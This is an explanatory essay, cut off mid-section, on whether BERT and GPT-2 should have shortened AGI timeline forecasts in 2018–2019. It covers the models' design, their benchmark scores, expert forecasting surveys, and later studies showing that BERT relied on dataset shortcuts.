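# Whether BERT and GPT-2 should have shortened AGI timelines when they were released

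## The two models and the forecasts they might have changed

BERT and GPT-2 are language models, computer systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Researchers at Google published BERT in October 2018, and OpenAI, an AI laboratory, announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Earlier systems had usually needed a special design for each language task, or thousands of examples that people had labelled by hand. BERT removed most of the need for special designs, and GPT-2 attempted several tasks without any labelled examples. A system that learns many skills from raw text looks at first like a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Whether the two models should have led people to expect AGI sooner depends on how much in them was new and on what people already expected.

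### The transformer

Both models are neural networks, which are long calculations containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training compares the network's predictions with the right answers and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a network's size. Until 2017 most language systems used recurrent networks, of which the LSTM (long short-term memory) was a common type. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, so it cannot start on the tenth word before finishing the ninth.

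Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and built a network, the transformer, around a component called attention. Each word enters the transformer as a list of numbers, to which the network adds a code for the word's position. From each list the network calculates three others: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query with every word's key to get a score for each pair, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives the word a new list that mixes the values in those proportions:

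Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts scores into weights. A small ordinary network then processes each word's new list of numbers, and each further layer repeats the whole process. In the sentence *The farmer fed the horse because it was hungry*, the numbers for "it" can incorporate information about "horse" in a single step, however many words separate them. The design processes all the words together, so it suits graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger translation model in three and a half days on eight such processors.

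### BERT: hidden words, then fine-tuning

The farmer sentence also shows how BERT's training differs from GPT-2's. In BERT's training, a word is hidden, as in *The farmer fed the ___ because it was hungry*, and the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It can use the words on both sides of the gap. Here the words after the gap help, because "it was hungry" suggests a single animal. The original text supplies the answer, so no one has to label anything.

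If a network with many layers reads in both directions, information about each word leaks back to that word's own position, which makes predicting it trivial. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, therefore trained the network to predict only a random 15% of the words (strictly, word pieces), most of them hidden behind a blank marker. Because the marker never appears when people later use the model, they swapped one in ten of the chosen words for a random word and left another one in ten unchanged. In a second training task, the network had to predict whether one passage followed another in the source, as it did half the time. The training text contained 3.3 billion words, 800 million from books and the rest from English Wikipedia. Devlin and colleagues trained versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and the larger took four days on 64 of Google's own AI chips.

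This first stage, pretraining, produces a network that is good at filling gaps and little else. In the second stage, fine-tuning, a user adapts the network to a particular task. To sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, for example, the user adds one small output layer and continues training the whole network on labelled reviews, typically for three or four passes. According to *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018), fine-tuning a leading question-answering system takes about 30 minutes on one of Google's cloud processors. Fine-tuning still required labelled examples, and the tasks in one of BERT's main tests each came with between 2,500 and 400,000 of them.

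### GPT-2: the next word, then nothing further

GPT-2 receives only the left-hand side: *The farmer fed the*. "Horse", "chickens" and "baby" are all still possible, and the network must spread its probability over them. It then receives *The farmer fed the horse* and must predict "because", and so on to the end. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the whole text, which is the product of its successive predictions:

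p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A network trained in this way can also write, since a computer can pick a likely next word, append it and repeat.

The more ambitious idea was that such a network would have to learn to perform tasks in order to predict text well. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues reasoned that a general system's output must depend on both the input and the task, and that ordinary language can state the task. The web already contains many tasks with their solutions. One page in their training text quotes a man who dislikes the word "perfume" and thinks it sounds somewhat better in French, "parfum". A network that predicts such pages well must have learned some translation. To test this, they used GPT-2 zero-shot, with no training on labelled examples and no change to its parameters. For reading comprehension,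 they supplied a document and some questions and took the continuation as the answer. Similarly, one could type the farmer sentence, add "in French:", and see what follows. On most such tasks, GPT-2 performed well below specialised systems.

Radford and colleagues trained their models on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links that had received at least three points from other users. This gave them about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They trained four models and called only the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2, although OpenAI soon used the name for all four.

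### How much of this was new

Three systems from earlier in 2018 had most of the parts. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, trained ULMFiT, an LSTM, to predict words in Wikipedia and then fine-tuned it to classify texts. They credited work from 2015 with the idea of fine-tuning a language model, though that earlier method had needed millions of documents from the same field as the task. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which combined a left-to-right LSTM with a right-to-left one. ELMo's parameters usually stayed fixed while it supplied extra information to a separate, specially designed system for each task. GPT-1 then combined fine-tuning with the transformer. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained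 it to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books and adapted it to many kinds of task with very little alteration.

| Model | Made public | Network | Training text | Use on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT | January 2018 | LSTM | 103 million words of Wikipedia | Fine-tuning, to classify texts |
| ELMo | February 2018 | Two LSTMs, one per direction | About 30 million sentences | Input to a separate system |
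| GPT-1 | 2018, before BERT | Transformer, left to right, about 117 million parameters | Over 7,000 books | Fine-tuning |
| BERT | October 2018 | Transformer, both directions, up to 340 million parameters | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | Fine-tuning |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Transformer, left to right, up to 1.5 billion parameters | 8 million web documents | Zero-shot |

BERT's own contribution was two-way training. Its larger version had about three times as many parameters as GPT-1, but Devlin and colleagues made the smaller version the same size as GPT-1 so that the two could be compared. They attributed most of the improvement to the new training tasks. The match was not exact, because BERT also trained on more text and processed four times as many words at each training step.

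OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The GPT-1 paper had already included some zero-shot tests in four settings. The GPT-2 paper was new in making zero-shot use its main subject and testing it on a much wider range of tasks.

A result should change a forecast only to the extent that it was unexpected. Howard and Ruder wrote in January 2018 that they expected better language models and more varied training text to improve performance on later tasks. Someone who had read that, and then the GPT-1 paper, would have learned less from BERT than someone who first encountered this line of work in October 2018.

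### Timelines, and what a median leaves out

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A full forecast gives a probability for every date, and some probability that AGI never comes. People usually shorten this to the median year, by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Two people can share a median of 2058 even if one gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving within 15 years and the other gives it 20%. That difference matters more than the shared median to anyone planning for those 15 years.

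Suppose that at the end of 2018 a forecaster assigns the probabilities in the middle column below. After seeing new evidence, she doubles her probability of AGI within 15 years. To keep the total at 100%, she reduces the probability of every later period, and of "never", in the same proportion.

| AGI by the end of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 10% | 20% |
| 2043 | 25% | 33% |
| 2058 | 50% | 56% |
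| 2078 | 70% | 73% |

If she spreads the probability evenly within each period, her median moves from 2058 to about 2054. If she had taken the extra ten points only from the years between 2033 and 2058, the median would not have moved. A survey that published only medians would show almost no change, even though her estimate of the near-term chance had doubled.

### Where forecasts stood before October 2018

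The example starts from realistic figures. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21%) responded. The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". HLMI is a stricter standard than AGI because it includes physical work and cost, so the same person should normally expect AGI no later than HLMI. Averaged together, the responses gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

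The second survey came just before BERT. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They avoided terms such as AGI and asked when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. They also distinguished a collection of specialised systems from a single "broadly capable" one. The closest match to AGI is a single broad system that can do 90% of these tasks. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a system within 32.5 years, or by about 2050.

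| Survey and event | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, HLMI, median answers | 15 years | 40 years | 100 years |
| 2016, all occupations automatable, median answers | 50 years | 90 years | 200 years |
| 2018, one broad system, 90% of tasks | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years |
| 2018, one broad system, 99% of tasks | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |

The 2016 rows come from the fuller results in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), published by AI Impacts, which ran the survey with academic collaborators. They show how rough these numbers are. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably fill every occupation, yet respondents put the automation of all occupations 50 years later than HLMI. Answers also varied with the wording of a single question. Respondents asked for the year when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median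 of 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Grace and colleagues found a 50% point of 30 years among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 among those who had studied in North America. The method of averaging also affected the results. When Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues re-analysed the 2016 answers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) to compare them with their own survey from late 2019, the 50% year came out as 2058, about three years earlier than the original calculation implied and a difference nearly as large as the shift in the invented example above.

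The 2018 sample is also biased toward shorter timelines, because more than a quarter of the complete responses came from a conference devoted to human-level AI, whose attendees gave shorter timelines than other respondents. With these reservations, an observer who deferred to researchers in September 2018 would have had a median AGI date between 2050 and 2070 and given AGI perhaps a 10% chance of arriving by the early 2030s.

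Those forecasts already assumed progress in language. In 2016, the researchers expected AI to surpass people at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026, but not at writing a bestselling book until 2049. BERT or GPT-2 could therefore justify shortening a timeline based on such expectations only if it was ahead of schedule or showed that progress came from a source that would carry over to many other tasks.

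### What an observer could know, and when

The evidence reached the public in stages, and three dates are useful for judging it.

The BERT paper appeared in October 2018. By 2 November Google had released the code and the trained models, so that outside researchers could check the results and look for weaknesses.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper, text samples hand-picked by its staff, and the smallest of the four models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) attributes the decision to withhold the other three to concern about misuse, such as fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. In February, an observer could read the full model's scores but could not prompt it, which limited independent scrutiny.

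By the end of 2019 that obstacle had gone. OpenAI released the second of GPT-2's four sizes in May, with a large collection of outputs from all four, and the third in August. The full model followed on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). (The paper lists the four sizes as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters; OpenAI's later announcements give 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million.) OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. An observer in December 2019 therefore had a year of criticism of BERT to draw on, free access to GPT-2, and a first look at a larger model of the same type.

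Events after that month cannot count for or against this observer's conclusions. If someone in 2019 gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2033, that estimate does not become more reasonable if AGI arrives in 2030, or less reasonable if it still hasn't arrived in 2050. The success or failure of later language models helps show which forecasts were accurate, but an accurate forecast can rest on poor reasons. Later writing can be used only as a record of the earlier period, as when a 2022 paper reports the answers researchers gave in 2019.

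## Transfer-learning gains and the tests that questioned them

The evidence BERT offered in October 2018 was its test scores. Transfer learning means applying what a network learned in pretraining to other tasks. If pretraining teaches a network something general, that one network should beat earlier systems on many different tasks. A suitable set of tasks for checking this already existed. In April 2018, *GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation), by Wang, Singh and colleagues, combined nine collections of English questions into one benchmark, a standard test with a common scoring method.

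### BERT's scores

Every GLUE question concerns one sentence or a pair of sentences, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured the human scores below by taking the majority answer of five paid online workers on up to 500 questions per task.

| Task | Question | Labelled training examples | GPT-1 | BERT (larger) | Humans |
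|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 59.5 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to the question? | 108,000 | 87.4 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review favourable? | 67,000 | 91.3 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
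| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 45.4 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | 7,000 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 86.3 |
| RTE | Does one sentence imply another? | 2,500 | 56.0 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | Does this pronoun refer to that noun? | 634 | – | 65.1 | 95.9 |

Most of these figures are percentages of correct answers. CoLA and STS-B use correlations, and QQP and MRPC use F1, a measure lowered by both missed and false matches. A perfect score is 100 on every task. A system that always gives the most common answer scores 65.1 on WNLI, and Devlin and colleagues excluded that task from their own comparison because they considered it problematic.

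On the official leaderboard, which counts all nine tasks, BERT scored 80.5 and GPT-1 72.8. On MNLI, the largest task, BERT gained 4.6 points.

The smaller BERT, which has about as many parameters as GPT-1, averaged 79.6 over the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI, compared with 75.1 for GPT-1 and 82.1 for the larger BERT. Nearly two-thirds of the seven-point improvement therefore came without an increase in size. Devlin and colleagues also retrained the smaller model on the same text to read only from left to right, as GPT-1 does, and without the task of predicting whether one passage follows another. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.1% on MNLI and from 86.7% to 77.5% on MRPC. Dropping the passage task alone lowered accuracy by at most half a point on either, so two-way reading accounted for most of the difference. This matters for forecasting because developers can keep adding parameters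 but can switch from one-way to two-way reading only once.

The larger BERT beat the smaller one on all eight tasks, and Devlin and colleagues reported that it did so especially where labelled examples were scarce. That would be important, since people need few examples to learn a new task and a general system should too. The scores only partly support this claim. The larger model gained an average of about 1.7 points on the four tasks with more than 60,000 examples and 3.3 points on the four with fewer than 10,000. But CoLA (8.4 points) and RTE (3.7) account for nearly all of the gain on the smaller tasks. The other two gained 0.7 and 0.4 points, less than any of the four tasks with more than 60,000 examples.

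BERT also did well on two tests outside GLUE. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has about 100,000 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage in which the system must mark the answer. The F1 score measures how much the marked words overlap with the accepted answer. A combination of seven BERT models, with extra training on another set of questions, scored 93.2, compared with 91.2 for humans. The best earlier entry, which did not use BERT, had already passed the human score with 91.7. SQuAD 2.0, the second version of the test, adds questions that the passage does not answer. BERT scored 83.1 on this version, five points above the previous best and six below humans.

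The other test, *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), was about everyday events. Systems were given a video caption and had to choose which of four sentences came next. For example, after a woman opens the hood of a car, she examines the engine. When the test was published in August 2018, the best system, which used ELMo, got 59.2% right. Two months later, GPT-1 reached 78.0% and BERT 86.3%. One expert scored 85%, and five people's combined answers scored 88%. Those human figures rest on 100 questions, so they have a sampling error of about three points, which is too large to show whether BERT was above or below human level.

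### A jump or the next step

Raw score gains are hard to compare because the last points on a test are usually the hardest to earn. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining gap to 100 that each system closed.

| Test | ELMo-based system | GPT-1 | BERT | Distance removed by GPT-1 | Distance removed by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 66.5 | 72.8 | 80.5 | 19% | 28% |
| MNLI | 76.4 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 24% | 26% |
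| SWAG | 59.2 | 78.0 | 86.3 | 46% | 38% |

By this measure, BERT's gain was larger than GPT-1's on GLUE as a whole, about equal on MNLI and smaller on SWAG. ELMo had earlier made gains of similar size. Peters and colleagues added it to existing systems, improving the best known result on every task they tried and cutting errors by up to 20%. BERT cut errors by 18% on the first version of SQuAD and by 23% on the second.

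The table somewhat overstates GPT-1's improvement, because the ELMo-based systems in it were not the strongest available. Wang and colleagues scored 70.0 on GLUE by training one ELMo-based system on all the tasks together. Before GPT-1, the best separate systems for the eight tasks, each with its own design, averaged 74.0. GPT-1 raised that average by only 1.1 points, and BERT raised it by another seven.

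Both descriptions are accurate, but the one that follows the method is more useful for forecasting. Three systems in eight months applied the same idea, pretraining on raw text, and each removed a substantial part of the remaining errors. Someone who noticed this by the summer of 2018 should have expected another improvement within about a year, but could reasonably have been surprised by how soon it came and how many tasks it covered.

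### How quickly the tests ran out

Seven months after BERT's release, Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on GLUE to see how much further systems could improve. Their workers read brief instructions, practised on 20 examples per task and scored 87.1 overall. On 24 May 2019 the best system, a BERT variant trained on several tasks together, scored 83.9. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues reported in *SuperGLUE* (2019) that another system had reached 88.4 by early July. GLUE had been released about 15 months earlier, and its makers had called it beyond the capabilities of current methods.

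The details of the human estimate suggest that this rapid collapse happened because the test was a poor measure of human ability, rather than because machines had approached it. On the Quora questions BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points, but Nangia and Bowman could not find simple instructions that matched the answers counted as correct. BERT could learn those conventions from 364,000 examples, while the workers had 20. When Nangia and Bowman looked only at questions on which all five workers agreed, the human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap widened from under seven points to ten.

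They also fine-tuned BERT on smaller training sets. With no more than 500 examples per task, its overall score dropped from 80.5 to 68.5, and its accuracy on MNLI from 86.7% to 61.8%. Both results were well below those of people who had practised on 20 examples per task, but the overall score was still slightly higher than the 66.5 of the ELMo-based system trained on all the examples. BERT had greatly reduced the amount of labelled data needed to reach a given performance, but it still needed much more than a person did.

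GLUE also included sentence pairs, not counted in the main score, that specialists wrote to test particular points of grammar, logic and general knowledge. For instance, *I have never seen a hummingbird* implies *I have never seen a hummingbird not flying*, but the reverse does not hold. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best system in the original paper scored 0.28 and six researchers averaged 0.80. By mid-2019 the leading systems had reached only 0.42, although their main scores were at human level.

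Wang and colleagues responded with SuperGLUE, which has eight harder tasks. In one, the test-taker reads the sentence *My body cast a shadow over the grass* and chooses whether this happened because the sun was rising or because someone had cut the grass. BERT chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for people. Overall, BERT scored 69.0, compared with 89.8 for humans and 47.1 for a system that always gives the most common answer. Extra training on related labelled examples raised BERT's score to 71.5.

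The 18-point gap is partly due to how Wang and colleagues chose the tasks. They ran a BERT-based system on the proposed tasks and discarded those that were too easy for it. The result shows that BERT was still much worse than an ordinary English speaker at plenty of simple language tasks, but not how far it was from people on language in general, because the tasks were not a random sample from a larger collection.

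Researchers were still describing one weakness when new systems largely overcame it. WNLI and its SuperGLUE counterpart test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to when only everyday knowledge can decide. In one item, Mark has told Pete lies about himself, Pete has put them in his book, and the text adds that "he" should have been more truthful. In May 2019 Nangia and Bowman reported that no system had ever done better on WNLI than always guessing the most common answer, and they called such tasks a serious blind spot of neural networks. By early July, researchers had raised the best score to 90.4%, against about 96% for people, by automatically generating additional training examples. BERT without the extra examples scored 64% on the SuperGLUE version, slightly worse than always guessing the most common answer. An observer had reason to distrust claims that the method could not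 do a given task, as well as claims that it had mastered one.

School exams avoid some of these problems because teachers write them for pupils rather than for computers. In September 2019 the Allen Institute for AI published *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, about Aristo, a system it had been developing since 2014. Aristo answered more than 90% of questions correctly on New York State's science exam for eighth-grade pupils, who are about 13, and more than 83% on the twelfth-grade exam. No previous system had passed 90% on the eighth-grade exam. Aristo combined several methods, and the institute gave the new language models much of the credit.

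The scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, so they leave out the parts of the exam that require reading a drawing or writing an explanation. A pupil who gets 90% on the rest can probably do those parts too, and can probably also carry out a simple experiment, but the result doesn't suggest that Aristo can. It does extend the evidence of transfer to factual questions about the world that were written for pupils rather than machines.

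### What BERT relied on

In 2019, four groups of researchers looked for ways a system could answer a test's questions correctly without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. Three of the groups examined BERT after fine-tuning.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) noted that when all the words of the second sentence in an MNLI pair also appear in the first, the first usually implies the second. In the training examples, 2,158 such pairs fit this rule and only 261 break it, so a network can do well by checking for shared words and ignoring their order. To find out whether BERT did this, they generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the words always overlap but the first sentence implies the second only half the time. For example, *The doctor was paid by the actor* does not imply *The doctor paid the actor*.

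The smaller BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the HANS pairs that fit the rule, it was right at least 95% of the time. On the three kinds of pairs that break the rule, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, where guessing would give 50%. It was never right when the second sentence exchanged subject and object, as in *The senators mentioned the artist* and *The artist mentioned the senators*. Online workers scored 76% on HANS and language specialists 97%, and the workers did equally well whether or not the rule held.

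A further experiment suggests that much of the problem lay in the training examples. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, and BERT then scored almost perfectly on HANS. To test whether it had merely memorised the sentence patterns, they repeated the experiment with some patterns left out of the training data. BERT's accuracy on one omitted pattern, sentences such as *Probably the artists saw the authors*, which does not imply that the artists saw the authors, still rose from 8% to 84%. On the passive sentences, also omitted, it remained at zero. BERT could evidently use word order when its training examples required it, but what it learned from some patterns did not reliably extend to others.

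In the second experiment, BERT's apparent ability disappeared completely. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) used a test in which the model is given a claim and a reason and must choose which of two further statements connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct connecting statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the alternative is that they all do. The best of 20 BERT runs scored 77%, three points below people without training in the task.

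Niven and Kao suspected that the wording of the two statements revealed the answer. When only one statement contained "not", it was the correct one 61% of the time. When they hid the claim and the reason, which makes the question meaningless, BERT still scored 71%. Restoring the reason alone raised its best result by four points, and restoring the claim alone raised it by two. They also made a mirrored copy of each question with the claim negated, so that the other statement became correct and no word favoured either answer. BERT's best result was then 53%, and its average was 50%.

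Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That conclusion is fair for the fine-tuned system, but the test had only 1,210 training examples, and a system could exploit single words in most of them. Five of the 20 runs failed to learn even these cues. The experiment is strong evidence that the 77% score did not reflect comprehension, but much weaker evidence about what BERT could have learned from more and better examples. They also described BERT as a very strong learner, because it relied less than simpler systems on the word "not" and picked up subtler combinations of cues.

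SWAG had a similar defect. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) showed BERT only the four possible endings, without the opening sentence. BERT still chose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 87% on the full question. When they also scrambled the words within each ending, it scored 60%. An older language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had largely learned to recognise that model's style.

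The researchers then built a harder test with the same kind of question. They used GPT-1 to generate wrong endings and BERT to distinguish them from the real ones, replacing the wrong endings that BERT spotted easily until it did little better than chance. People then removed any wrong endings that sounded realistic. In one question, a man takes out a sharpening stone and a knife and explains how to sharpen the knife. BERT put almost all its probability on an ending in which he smooths the stone with the knife, rather than the sensible one, in which he slices paper to show how sharp the knife has become. On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and the larger BERT scored 47.3%, where guessing gives 25%.

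As with SuperGLUE, the researchers had selected questions that BERT got wrong, so the low score is unsurprising by itself. A BERT model fine-tuned on the original SWAG got only 35% on the new questions, which is more informative. If it had learned something about everyday events from SWAG's captions, it should have kept more of that ability when the style of the wrong endings changed.

Zellers and colleagues also made one of the few attempts of the period to estimate how much computing it would take to close such a gap. They plotted the accuracy of existing systems against the computing used in pretraining and extended the line. They estimated that, unless methods improved, human-level performance would take about a billion hours on a fast graphics processor of the time, or more than 100,000 years. The estimate was rough, as they acknowledged, because it rested on a handful of systems with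 different designs. But unlike the test scores, it gave forecasters an amount of computing to compare with expected spending and the falling price of computing.

In all three results, BERT's weaknesses may have come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, ruled this out by testing BERT without fine-tuning, using fill-in-the-blank sentences from earlier psychology experiments. BERT gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" for both *A robin is a ___* and *A robin is not a ___*. Across sentences of this kind, it gave the higher probability to the word that made the sentence true in every affirmative case and in none of the negated ones.

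Of the four results, this 100% against 0% is the most quotable and needs the most careful interpretation. The set had only 72 sentences. BERT estimates which word is likely, and since almost nobody writes that a robin is not a tree, "tree" is an unlikely word there even though it makes the sentence true. In a very small number of more natural sentences, such as *Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___*, the larger BERT gave the true word a higher probability every time. Ettinger thought that such statements were probably more common in the training text. In the original psychology experiment, people's brain responses about 400 milliseconds after a word also indicated that "bird" was the expected ending of the negative sentence, although people go on to work out that the sentence is false.

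Some of BERT's other failures on Ettinger's tests are harder to excuse. In one item, Pablo wants to cut some lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from his neighbour. BERT's five most likely words were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". A neighbour might lend any of these, but none would cut wood. BERT's top five included the expected word in about half of the 34 items of this kind. However, when a sentence reversed who did what to whom, the larger BERT adjusted its probabilities in the right direction in 86% of cases. It was therefore at least somewhat sensitive to word order, although the HANS scores alone might suggest otherwise.

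### Which conclusions survived

The experiments of 2019 showed that BERT's headline scores from late 2018 were not good evidence that it understood language nearly as well as people do, or that the hardest part of AGI was therefore close. The near-human results came from questions that resembled the training examples, and in the cases that researchers examined closely, a large part of the performance depended on accidental features of the questions. When researchers changed those features, BERT fell far behind people. It scored at chance on the argument test, below chance on the HANS pairs that break the rule, and 47% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. AGI would have to solve problems that do not come in a familiar format with thousands of solved examples.

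A second argument uses only the comparison between systems, in which one pretrained network with minor additions outperformed many specialised designs. Shortcuts do not obviously affect this comparison, because earlier systems had the same training examples and could exploit the same accidental patterns. A serious objection is that BERT might have won mainly because it was better at finding shortcuts, in which case the tests measured the transfer of something less valuable than linguistic ability. This is largely what happened on SWAG, where BERT did better with the endings alone than the best ELMo-based system had done with the complete question.

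The tests designed to block shortcuts show how much of the objection holds, because they measure whether BERT kept its lead. BERT beat the ELMo-based system by 27 points on SWAG but by only 14 on HellaSwag. On the HANS pairs that break the word-overlap rule, it scored badly but better than two of the three older designs in every category. On the specialists' sentence pairs in GLUE, scores rose from 0.28 for ELMo-based systems to 0.42 for the leaders of 2019. On SuperGLUE, where the selection of tasks worked against BERT, it was 25 points ahead of a simple system that averages the meanings of individual words. The lead disappeared only on the argument test. The gain from pretraining was therefore real and fairly broad, but smaller than the original scores implied.

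BERT gave forecasters good evidence that learning from raw text would keep improving systems for reading and classifying language, but much weaker evidence about the other abilities AGI requires. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE and SuperGLUE became accepted as general markers of progress in language processing, which suggested that success on their tasks meant progress towards language understanding as a whole. All of those tasks give the system a short English text and require a choice, a rating or a marked phrase. None requires it to write a page, carry out a plan over several days, or notice that it has misunderstood its instructions. The surveys of 2016 and 2018 asked when machines could do people's jobs, but scores on these tests could not be converted into a share of paid work.

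## GPT-2's text and what it showed about understanding

GPT-2 could write whole pages, which none of BERT's tests had required. Readers drew three easily confused conclusions from those pages: that it wrote fluently, that it had learned a model of the world, and that training networks to predict text would eventually lead to general intelligence. A model of the world here means information about what things are and how one event leads to another, stored in a form that a system can use to work out what happens in a new situation. By the end of 2019 even GPT-2's critics accepted that it was fluent, but they disputed whether the fluency was evidence of anything more.

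### Scores without training for the task

GPT-2 did best at predicting text, the task it was trained to do. Radford and colleagues tested it on eight standard datasets for comparing language models. It set new records on seven of them without having trained on any.

The largest improvement was on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word people can guess only after reading at least 50 words of context. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. The best earlier perplexity on LAMBADA was 99.8, and GPT-2 reached 8.6. It guessed the exact word 52.7% of the time, and 63.2% once the researchers had ruled out very common words, which rarely end a sentence. GPT-2 fell short of the record on only one collection, where its perplexity was nearly double the best earlier figure. The sentences in that collection are shuffled, so none helps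 to predict the next. Much of GPT-2's advantage elsewhere apparently came from using long stretches of context.

Radford and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 had already seen the test passages by looking for eight-word sequences that the test sets shared with its training text. The average overlap was 3.2%, compared with 5.9% between the test sets and their own official training data. Excluding every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy only to 62.9%.

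The results on other tasks were much more uneven. In the table, the "simple method" means guessing on the multiple-choice tests, using three random sentences from the article as the summary, and giving the most common answer to factual questions.

| Test | GPT-2 | Simple method | Best other system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing noun in a children's book, ten choices (% right) | 93.3 | 10 | 85.7 | 96 |
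| LAMBADA, last word (% right) | 63.2 | – | 59.2 | over 95 |
| Winograd schemas (% right) | 70.7 | 50 | 63.7 | over 92 |
| CoQA, questions about a document (F1) | 55 | – | nearly 89 | 89 |
| News summaries (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | 21.0 | 32.8 | – |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | – | 33.5 | – |
| Factual questions (% right) | 4.1 | 1.0 | 30 to 50 | 14 |

GPT-2's result on CoQA was the most impressive of these results for a system with no training in the task. CoQA consists of documents and conversations about them, in which a question such as "Why?" makes sense only after reading the earlier ones. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions with answers. Some of this success came from crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document. In one published example, the document says that a secretary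 lives in Sweden, and GPT-2 answered that she lives in Stockholm.

Winograd schemas are pronoun puzzles like those in GLUE's WNLI task. In *The lions ate the zebras because they are predators*, "they" must refer to the lions. The researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate and took the version GPT-2 gave a higher probability as its answer. The set has only 273 puzzles, so GPT-2's seven-point lead over the previous record amounts to 19 puzzles.

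To get summaries, the researchers typed "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) after a news article, let GPT-2 continue and kept the first three sentences it wrote. Web writers often put that label before a short version of a long post. ROUGE, which measures overlap with a summary written by a person, averaged 21.4 with the label and 15.0 without it. The label therefore changed what GPT-2 did, although nobody had trained the model to respond to it. The summaries were still poor. They scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article and ten points lower than its first three, and GPT-2 mixed up details such as the number of cars in a crash.

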